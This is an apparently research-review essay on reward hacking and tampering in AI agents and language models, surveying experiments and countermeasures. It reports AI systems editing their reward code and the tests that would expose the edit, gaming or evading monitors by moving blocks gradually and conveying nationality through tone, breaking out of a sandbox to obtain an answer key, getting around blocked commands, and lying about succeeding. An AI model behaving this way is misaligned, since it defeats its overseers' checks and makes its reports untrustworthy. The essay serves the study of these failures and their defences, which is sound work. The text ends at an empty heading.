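Monitoring can greatly reduce the chance that the agent ever succeeds. If people notice half of all failed attempts and stop the agent as soon as they notice one, that chance falls to about 0.2%. This assumes that attempts are equally easy to notice and that the agent learns nothing from its failures. A capable agent would choose the attempts that people are least likely to notice, and might make none until it was confident of success. If designers knew how to give the agent a goal that removed its motive to wirehead, they would not have to rely on catching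 its attempts.

### Barriers for agents of limited ability

Restriction can be useful without working against every possible agent. Lenat only needed a layer of code that Eurisko could not modify, and did not have to know how to give the program the right goal. Yampolskiy thinks inaccessible reward functions are likely to work for all early systems and those below human level, and his objections concern superintelligent systems.

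Tyler's verdict that walling off an agent's utility function "seems destined to fail" is also limited to superintelligent systems that, by assumption, have complete access to their inner workings. That assumption rules out a successful barrier. In the same essay, he points out that societies keep most people from counterfeiting money or robbing banks, largely through policing and surveillance. The police are no cleverer than the criminals, so restrictions can work against agents about as able as those who enforce them. But most people also have other reasons not to rob banks, so policing is only part of the explanation.

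Fallible agents may need restrictions even if they have the right goal. Yampolskiy imagines an agent that correctly judges the consequences of changing its reward function 99% of the time. He expects a superintelligent machine with that error rate, making trillions of decisions per second, to go wrong almost at once. This exaggerates the danger, since few of those decisions need to involve modifying itself, and a cautious agent could reject any change it was unsure of. But the risk of error is still a good reason to limit which changes an agent can make to itself while its predictions are unreliable, as Yudkowsky also recommended.

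A long record of good behaviour does not show that a barrier has become unnecessary, because an agent that wants to tamper but cannot will behave much like one that does not want to. It also does not show that the barrier will hold once the agent becomes more capable. Some recent models have already escaped from test environments meant to contain them.

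## Experiments that change what the agent is trained or told to pursue

A fair test of changing an agent's goal compares two agents that have the same opportunity to tamper and differ only in their goals. Early demonstrations lacked that comparison. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) gave an approximation of AIXI access to a tile that maximised its reward, as Majha and colleagues later did. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, looked for an ordinary source of reward until the tile was within six steps, then went straight to it. After that, it had no incentive to do anything useful, because every action earned the maximum reward.

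Aslanides gave no agent with a different goal access to the tile, so the demonstration cannot show whether a different goal would have helped.

### Feedback about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, made the comparison with neural networks. Their agents were tasked with collecting apples in REALab, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind researchers built to study tampering. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The simulator represented each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks in the room, so an agent could change the feedback it received by pushing a block.

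Uesato and colleagues replaced reward with approval, a score that a supervisor gives each action after considering its long-term consequences. The agent tries to maximise approval only for its present action, so it has no reason to cross the room to the blocks, because the supervisor does not approve of walking towards them. But it still gains by pushing a block within reach, because the push raises the score it is about to receive.

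Decoupling is meant to remove this gain. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agent's policy picks an action to take and, independently, an action to ask about, called the query.
2. The agent takes the action.
3. The supervisor scores the query.
4. The score passes through the blocks, which the agent's action may have moved.
5. Training makes the *queried* action more or less likely, depending on the score that arrives.

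Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or push a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. It currently does each half the time. If the supervisor scores the action the agent took, working brings 1 and pushing brings 10, so training favours pushing. With decoupling, half of all scores arrive just after a push, whichever action the supervisor was asked to score. Queries about working therefore bring 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 on average, and queries about pushing bring 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. This one-point difference stays the same however much a push adds, so training favours working.

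The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. This assumption fails for an action that raises only the scores of queries about itself, such as persuading the supervisor that pushing blocks is admirable. Uesato and colleagues accept that it is too strong for many real settings.

The action and the query can also easily stop being independent. One version of the method keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and its policy shifts as the estimates change. When the policy favours pushing, the agent both pushes more and asks about pushing more, so queries about pushing tend to coincide with inflated scores. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to queries that the policy was likely to make. They ran each version of a two-action example 100 times. The agent preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with decoupling and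 the correction, 15 with decoupling alone and none without decoupling.

An episode of the apple task counted as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed by more than 10 points from the score the simulator had sent. The approval results in the table come from agents trained with policy gradients.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
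| Standard reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval for the present action. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but did not seek blocks out. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from the blocks and presumably knocked them by accident.

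The penalty failed for a different reason. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught all the tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The penalty left the agent's reason to tamper in place, so the agent kept trying ways around it during training, much as Welch expected would happen with barriers in general.

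These conditions favour approval. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, whereas a person would have to imagine the results of actions that nobody took. *REALab* (2020) also acknowledges that its blocks are less involved in the agent's task than people are in the real world, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation.

Uesato and colleagues use "incentive" to mean the direction in which training pushes a policy. Their experiment shows that decoupled training does not push agents towards tampering. The researchers leave open whether the agents would tamper if they met an unfamiliar opportunity to do so after training.

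### Approval in place of consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied a similar idea to language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training maximises only:

*immediate reward + the overseer's approval of this step*

In MONA, the approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later, and the overseer must not base it on what actually happens. A model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance. Like Cohen and colleagues' agent in a sealed room, MONA combines a change of goal with a limit on planning.

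MONA targets hacks that take at least two steps, none of which would raise the reward alone. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. Suppose any correct set of tests earns 1, and the model's code passes all of an easy set but only 60% of a thorough one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards for the two steps, so easy tests earn 2 and thorough ones 1.6, and the model learns to write easy tests. MONA rewards the tests separately from the code, so both sets earn 1 and easy tests have no advantage.

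With ordinary training, the models learned to write trivial tests, which they passed, but they did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests and higher on the researchers' tests.

In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced models that conveyed nationality through tone. One described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these models did much worse,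 while models trained with MONA did about as well as before.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The models still conveyed nationality covertly, through tone, so the monitor was not the cause of the concealment.

The remaining experiment comes closest to wireheading. An agent in a grid world with two boxes earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes in, which raises its total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

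That agent had an unusually good overseer, because the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already did the task without hacking. When they added errors to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, and planning further ahead made hacking more likely. Even with large errors, they found a planning horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

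MONA lowered the scores that could be measured. The loan models, for example, reached only about the best score available without using nationality. That was the intended result, but the same limit would also rule out good strategies whose value no overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in a Go game that the program AlphaGo won against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players at the time, and a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. For this reason they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still detect and correct.

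The protection also depends on approval being independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to influence the frozen copy through tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid world and examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

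MONA also does not prevent hacks that take one step. A model can still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers, or mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the reward for longer hacks does not guarantee that a model will avoid them, since it may have acquired a tendency to hack outside this training.

### From flattery to editing the reward

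*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) studied how such an inclination might develop. Denison and colleagues trained language models at Anthropic on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. A model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, then by flattering a user's work, and later by altering a checklist to hide that it had not finished a job. They kept a final task for testing, in which the model could edit the code that calculated its reward.

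Models trained on the whole series edited their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials they also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful did neither in 100,000 trials. Since no earlier task had rewarded editing the reward code, the models must have generalised from milder kinds of gaming. But the rate was low even after training designed to encourage gaming, which gives some support to Turner's prediction about ordinary training.

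Denison and colleagues then retrained models not to game the early tasks. This reduced reward editing in the final task but did not eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training did not eliminate it either. Correcting the gaming that developers notice may therefore leave some undetected tampering in place.

### Asking for the hack during training

Developers often cannot correct the feedback either, because they do not know where it is wrong. Inoculation prompting, which two teams described in October 2025, leaves faulty training data as it is but changes the accompanying instructions to ask for the hack. A model that hacks during training is then following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to hack when nobody has asked.

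In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to imitate solutions to programming problems, all of them hacks that passed the one visible test and failed on other inputs. They added an instruction asking for this kind of code to each training problem, and removed it when they tested the model. The model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training, although it had trained only on hacks. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

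The method also reduced a model's reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, its agreement with users' wrong answers in arithmetic, and its abusiveness in online arguments. But small changes in wording could greatly affect how well it worked. For the arithmetic task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. In four of five cases, instructions that produced it more strongly also tended to protect better against it later, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule could not help with the Qwen model, which had not been trained to follow instructions and did not hack under any of them.

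Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in capitalised Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. To explain this, they propose that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so learning the answers requires less change to how the model behaves in general. In support of this, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model the fact.

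They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or reward hacking, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced this malice. But the model kept the narrow fault and still hacked rewards without the instruction, which had protected only against the malice it described.

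*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests inoculation against direct tampering with a measure. Its models solve number puzzles and can also edit the file that checks their answers. Two Qwen models exploited this loophole in nearly every training attempt when an instruction pointed it out, but almost never after the researchers removed the instruction.

Instructions have less effect when they are given only after training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games, each with a hidden solution they could find and a bug they could exploit. Some models cheated even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. So far, there is little evidence for other ways of changing what a model learns from flawed training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not inoculate a model against the emergent misalignment that reward hacking causes. *Evaluation-Conditioned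 Training* (2026) proposes labelling training examples by how they will be evaluated, so that a model can learn what stricter evaluation would favour. It tests the idea only in two deliberately small experiments.

### Hidden or removed

An inoculated model that behaves well without the instruction may have lost the unwanted behaviour, or may still show it when given the right cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds evidence that the behaviour remained in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models looked safe in the standard test but gave misaligned answers under several other instructions, including a harmless one.

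*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) measured the same effect for hacks in programming problems, using a version of inoculation that adds some honest solutions to the training data. The table shows the share of new problems on which each model hard-coded the answer, both when the prompt asked for this and when it didn't.

| Model | Before training, asked | Trained without inoculation, not asked | Inoculated, not asked | Inoculated, asked |
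|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 31.5% | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma | 96.9% | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo | 40.1% | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

The inoculated Qwen and OLMo models hacked about twice as often on request as they had before training. They had learned to hack, but mainly when asked. If Africa and Holmes had tested the models only without the request, inoculation would have appeared to prevent them from learning to hack. The Gemma result is less informative because that model nearly always complied with the request even before training.

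A user's request to hack is an obvious cue, and developers may not mind if a model follows it. The harmless instruction in *Conditional misalignment* is more worrying because nobody would expect it to have that effect. The question also matters in practice because, according to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

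Africa and Holmes taught each model an invented word, used it as the training instruction, and deleted it before deployment so that no user could type it. When asked to hard-code, Qwen still did so 29.7% of the time, close to its rate before training. OLMo's rate fell to 10.4%, but Gemma's was still 73.7%. The method did not reduce sycophancy or harassment when the models were asked for either. Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides a behaviour rather than deleting it. In a related test with reckless sports advice, an attacker with access to the models' weights could restore much of the behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen.

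They compared this with gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from flagged examples to a separate set of parameters that developers then delete. After gradient routing, OLMo hard-coded only 5.0% of answers even when asked to, but it solved 49.9% of problems correctly, compared with 60.3% after ordinary inoculation. Training broke down with Qwen, which solved almost no problems. Deleting what a model has learned about hacking is closer to removing a motive than to hiding it behind a cue, but developers must first identify the examples that contain hacks. Inoculation requires less detailed knowledge because one instruction can cover a whole dataset, but the instruction still has to describe the fault. Neither method offers much protection against a form of tampering that developers have not noticed.

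## Experiments that change what the agent can reach or knows

A barrier around the measure could protect it even from tampering that developers have not noticed. Experimenters can check this by comparing the same model with and without the barrier. They can also vary what the model knows about cheating while leaving it able to cheat.

### Who sets the grade

David Africa and Hans Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin by proving when tampering beats honest work. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the agent always has an action available that makes the reward it observes equal to 1, and that honest actions earn at most r on average, where r is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, an agent that tampers at every step earns 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent can earn. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best earns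 at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is:

*1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r*

Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent cares about the future. If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step, the agent gives up at least 0.2 with each honest step. This advantage may disappear when the agent can earn full reward honestly. The proof also concerns the best policy for getting reward, which training may not find.

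To see what training does find, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three ways:

- **Control.** The model gives an answer, and an outside check of the answer sets the reward.
- **Honest.** The model also grades its own answer, but the outside check still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's grade for its own answer is the reward.

The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside check, both were about 0.20. The low accuracy is unsurprising because a self-graded reward need not depend on the quality of the answer, so the model learns little about the task from it. Mistral, however, reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic even while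 inflating its grades.

The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 for self-graded summaries, but by only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous because the model is less confident of earning reward honestly.

The Honest models graded themselves under the same instructions but had no control over the reward, so they show how much of this inflation came from that control. Their grades were about right or slightly low for reviews and arithmetic. For summaries they were still about 0.55 too high, so taking away control removed less than half of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring method, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, and a model that rates it highly is not really overconfident.

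This is clear evidence that taking away control of the reward removes a pressure to tamper. But the Honest models' grades had no effect, so the models had no barrier to attack. Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades anyway, if it realised that people would use them to decide whether to deploy it.

### Access to the tests

Programming tests are a more realistic measure, since a model that writes software can often open and edit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench and real faults in large software projects from SWE-bench. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the written specification, for example by requiring a function to return 3 when the correct answer was 2. They told the models to follow the specification, so any model that passed had cheated.

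The models could read and edit the tests, although they had been told not to edit them. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where the researchers had changed one expected answer, and on 54% of those where they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. It cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks, presumably because tests help show what the software should do. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks while preventing models from editing the tests. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. However, models could still recognise a particular test and produce the answer needed to pass it.

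Hiding tests limits both what a model can reach and what it knows, while read-only access limits only what it can reach. The comparison therefore supports the earlier worry that a programming assistant becomes less useful without knowing how people measure its work.

Zhong and colleagues also compared four versions of the instructions, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest told the model to pass every test, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. In another experiment, they let models end a task by asking for human help. The table gives results for tasks with contradictory tests.

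| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

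Stricter wording worked much better on the short problems than on the large projects. The option to ask for help greatly reduced cheating by the OpenAI models with little loss of honest performance, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This option expands what the model can do instead of restricting it. Some of the cheating evidently happened because models had no accepted way to give up.

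A model can't pass an impossible task honestly. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, instead measured how often 13 models took forbidden shortcuts on tasks they could complete honestly. In one task, a model had to search a large log for certain entries. OpenAI's o3 found a grading system file that already listed them and copied the list. When Thaman removed the file from the workspace, o3 searched the log properly.

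Thaman combined several changes of this kind, such as protecting the files that affect grading, checking each step of the work and limiting which files a model could read. Together they reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed 82.8% of tasks correctly, compared with 83.2% before, a difference too small to be significant. Unlike hiding the tests, these changes mostly took away things that were of no use for honest work. The true exploit rates could be higher, since Thaman's detector followed fixed rules and might have missed unfamiliar exploits.

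Such barriers are also easy to set up. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies ways of suppressing reward hacking by intervening inside a model, acknowledges that restricting the model's permission to edit the tests is generally simpler.

### What a model reads about itself

None of these barriers changed what a model had learned about cheating before it started work. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) changed this using fictional documents. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one set about a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and another about a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The researchers then continued training several Anthropic models on one set or the other, before teaching them to act as assistants.

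The researchers tested the models on requests that slightly encouraged hacking, such as a request for a very persuasive phone review, where exaggerating the phone's features counted as a hack. They also checked the models' private reasoning for attempts to maximise reward. The table gives results for XL, the largest model in one series, and for a separate Haiku model.

| Model and behaviour | No documents | Documents in which Claude hacks | Documents in which Claude never hacks |
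|---|---|---|---|
| XL, hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Direct tampering was much rarer. In a programming test, Haiku models could overwrite the function that graded them. After minimal further training, the model trained on documents about a hacking Claude tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on no documents. Only the first model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

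More realistic assistant training eliminated this tampering or reduced it to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Some milder effects survived in much weaker form. In another experiment, ordinary training made reward-seeking very rare but concealed a tendency left by documents about a hacking Claude. When the researchers then trained the models in an environment that encouraged hacking, the models trained on those documents came to seek reward substantially more often than the others.

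These results are only indirect evidence about keeping a model ignorant, because the documents described Claude's character more than methods of cheating. The instructions for the programming test disclosed the weakness in the grading code, so every model had the knowledge it needed to cheat. The models differed in how their documents portrayed systems like them. This fits Turner's suggestion that a model may imitate the reward-chasing AI systems it reads about.

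Filtering out every document that contains words related to reward hacking would also remove helpful ones. The documents about an honest Claude contained those words about as often as the other set, yet they reduced hacking in most of the models. Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model would normally be trained on.

### Teaching particular exploits

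In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge more directly useful for cheating. They described particular exploits in either synthetic documents or task instructions, then used reinforcement learning to train the models in programming environments where those exploits worked. The environments came from Anthropic's own training.

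The models learned to hack, and the effects spread well beyond programming. According to the summary in *Countdown-Code*, they also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged software meant for safety work. Preventing the hacking helped, as did two countermeasures that don't restrict what the models can do, more varied safety training and inoculation prompting.

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's training, so it was unclear whether other models would behave the same way. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. They used three exploits and about 70,000 synthetic documents.

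The models learned about the exploits from the documents. When the researchers asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned one of the three exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models that had not read the documents. But before reinforcement learning, the models that had read the documents hardly ever used an exploit unless the researchers encouraged it. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models hacked reliably and neither GPT-OSS model did.

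The GPT-OSS models could learn to hack, however. When the researchers described the exploits in each task's instructions and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. Having read about an exploit earlier was therefore not always enough for a model to learn to use it, but a description in the task's instructions usually was, even with a prohibition. The comparison models trained in environments where the exploits did not work, so we can use them to measure the effects of learning to hack, but not to tell whether an uninformed model would have found the exploits itself.

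The wider misalignment was much less consistent than in Anthropic's models. In one run, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on a test designed to tempt it to, but behaved badly in at most 5.5% of trials on any other test. Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. They suggest that their models may have memorised three exploits instead of learning to look for reward in general.

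### Removing the examples

If knowledge of exploits leads to hacking, removing it from the training data should help. The number puzzles in *Countdown-Code* allow a direct comparison because a program can check exactly whether a model solved a puzzle or cheated. The researchers collected about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the puzzles' tests. In about 1.2% of them, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to.

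A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did not learn to cheat when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly. When they first trained it to imitate o4-mini's solutions, including the few that cheated, and then applied the same reinforcement learning, it cheated on over 96% of puzzles. It also cheated more on an ordinary programming benchmark, where the share of its passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%.

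The researchers then removed the cheating solutions and repeated the process. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result of any countermeasure they tried. The model could still edit the files and would have earned reward for doing so. This result supports limiting knowledge more strongly than either experiment with synthetic documents, because the researchers changed only what the model had seen.

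But two of the eight models in the study learned to cheat without any examples. One of them, which had only 3 billion parameters, changed the puzzle into one that it could solve, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model trained on o4-mini's solutions disabled the check on its answers. The smaller model cheated on about 60% of puzzles, so keeping examples away from a model does not guarantee that it won't learn to cheat.

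Models may also know how to cheat before anyone shows them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that training on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. Some models showed some ability to find a few other exploits only after training. For most exploits, then, leaving out the examples would have done more to keep models from cheating habitually than to keep them from discovering how.

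Filtering also depends on recognising the cheating, which is easy for number puzzles but harder elsewhere. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) examines tasks in which a monitor can detect only some kinds of hack. When the researchers discarded or penalised the hacks the monitor caught, the models learned to hack almost entirely in ways it could not catch. The tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues used as a penalty failed in much the same way.

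The researchers had more success with a version of gradient routing. During training, a model hacked in up to 38% of attempts by writing trivial tests. After they deleted the part of the model that held what it had learned from flagged examples, hacking of every kind fell nearly to zero. The monitor had to catch some of the hacks, but not all of them. Unlike a filter, this method lets the model learn to hack and then removes what it learned.

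### Harder tasks and more capable models

A restriction that works on today's tasks may fail on harder ones. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without changing the exploits available. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited the tasks more often. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never cheated on the standard tasks, but did so in 1.8% of runs on the harder ones. That increase alone is too small to be conclusive, but the pattern across all the models is clear.

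Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more cheating on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible. Thaman's models could choose between honest work and cheating, so harder honest work made cheating more attractive. Honest work could never pass Zhong's tasks, so greater difficulty may only have made it harder to understand the software well enough to cheat.

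The model's ability matters as well as difficulty. More capable models generally cheated more often in *ImpossibleBench*, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents that describe Claude hacking, and reasoning about reward increased more in the larger models. A stronger model may draw more conclusions from the same information, so a filter that keeps a small model ignorant could be too weak for a large one. Thaman expects protections around the grading system to bring diminishing returns unless designers keep improving them, which is similar to the arms race Welch describes.

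Most of these experiments tested barriers against models that took easy shortcuts when they found them. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) produced a more determined model by training a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were hackable. They intended this as a plausible picture of what ordinary training might produce if developers did little to prevent reward hacking.

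The resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its isolated environment and attacked other systems to obtain an answer key. The model never made such attacks before this training. The trained model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, which counts against Turner's prediction that ordinary training would not produce a system that interferes with how it is rewarded in order to get reward. Yet the model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode.

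This supports Turner's advice to keep the reward button away from an agent while its goals are forming. Closing loopholes during training stops a model from cheating there, and may also stop it from developing a motive to get past barriers elsewhere. But developers would have to find those loopholes before the model does. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

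## What has been observed in frontier models

Developers and outside evaluators have also seen frontier models, the most capable of their time, cheat on ordinary tests. Some of this cheating did real damage, which laboratory experiments avoid. But nobody ran a comparison alongside these cases, so their causes are harder to establish.

### Telling models not to cheat

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. It also tested whether different instructions would stop them. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

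| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and a ten-point difference could come from just two of them. The table is therefore weak evidence that any of these instructions helped or harmed, but better evidence that none came close to working. Zhong and colleagues later had more success with stricter wording, mainly on short problems.

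Some models may not have regarded their exploits as cheating. According to Rogero, models in Thaman's benchmark gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes with an exploit, which Thaman took as a sign that they often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

Cheating remained common in 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming tasks. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Anthropic found 18 attempts by Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key to a web-browsing test, two of which succeeded.

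A model that looks up an answer doesn't change the measure it is scored by, so most of these cases are reward hacking without tampering. Hiding the answers should prevent them, but models often look for a way around restrictions. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts software, their agents tried other commands that would get around the block.

Cheating also happens outside tests. The research organisation Transluce searched records of real programming sessions for cases where agents lied about succeeding or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of sessions. It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among GPT models, but on the benchmark SpecBench more capable models cheated less.

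### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

By June 2026, cheating had made the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. METR gives each model over 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR then estimates the length of task the model completes half the time, known as its 50% time horizon. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

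The estimate of Sol's horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluators discard the four attempts. The rule for counting cheating therefore determines whether the model's horizon is shorter than these tasks, longer than them or exactly as long, even though its behaviour is the same.

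METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, because cheating can distort capability estimates even when evaluators detect it. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures could understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

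### The attack on Hugging Face

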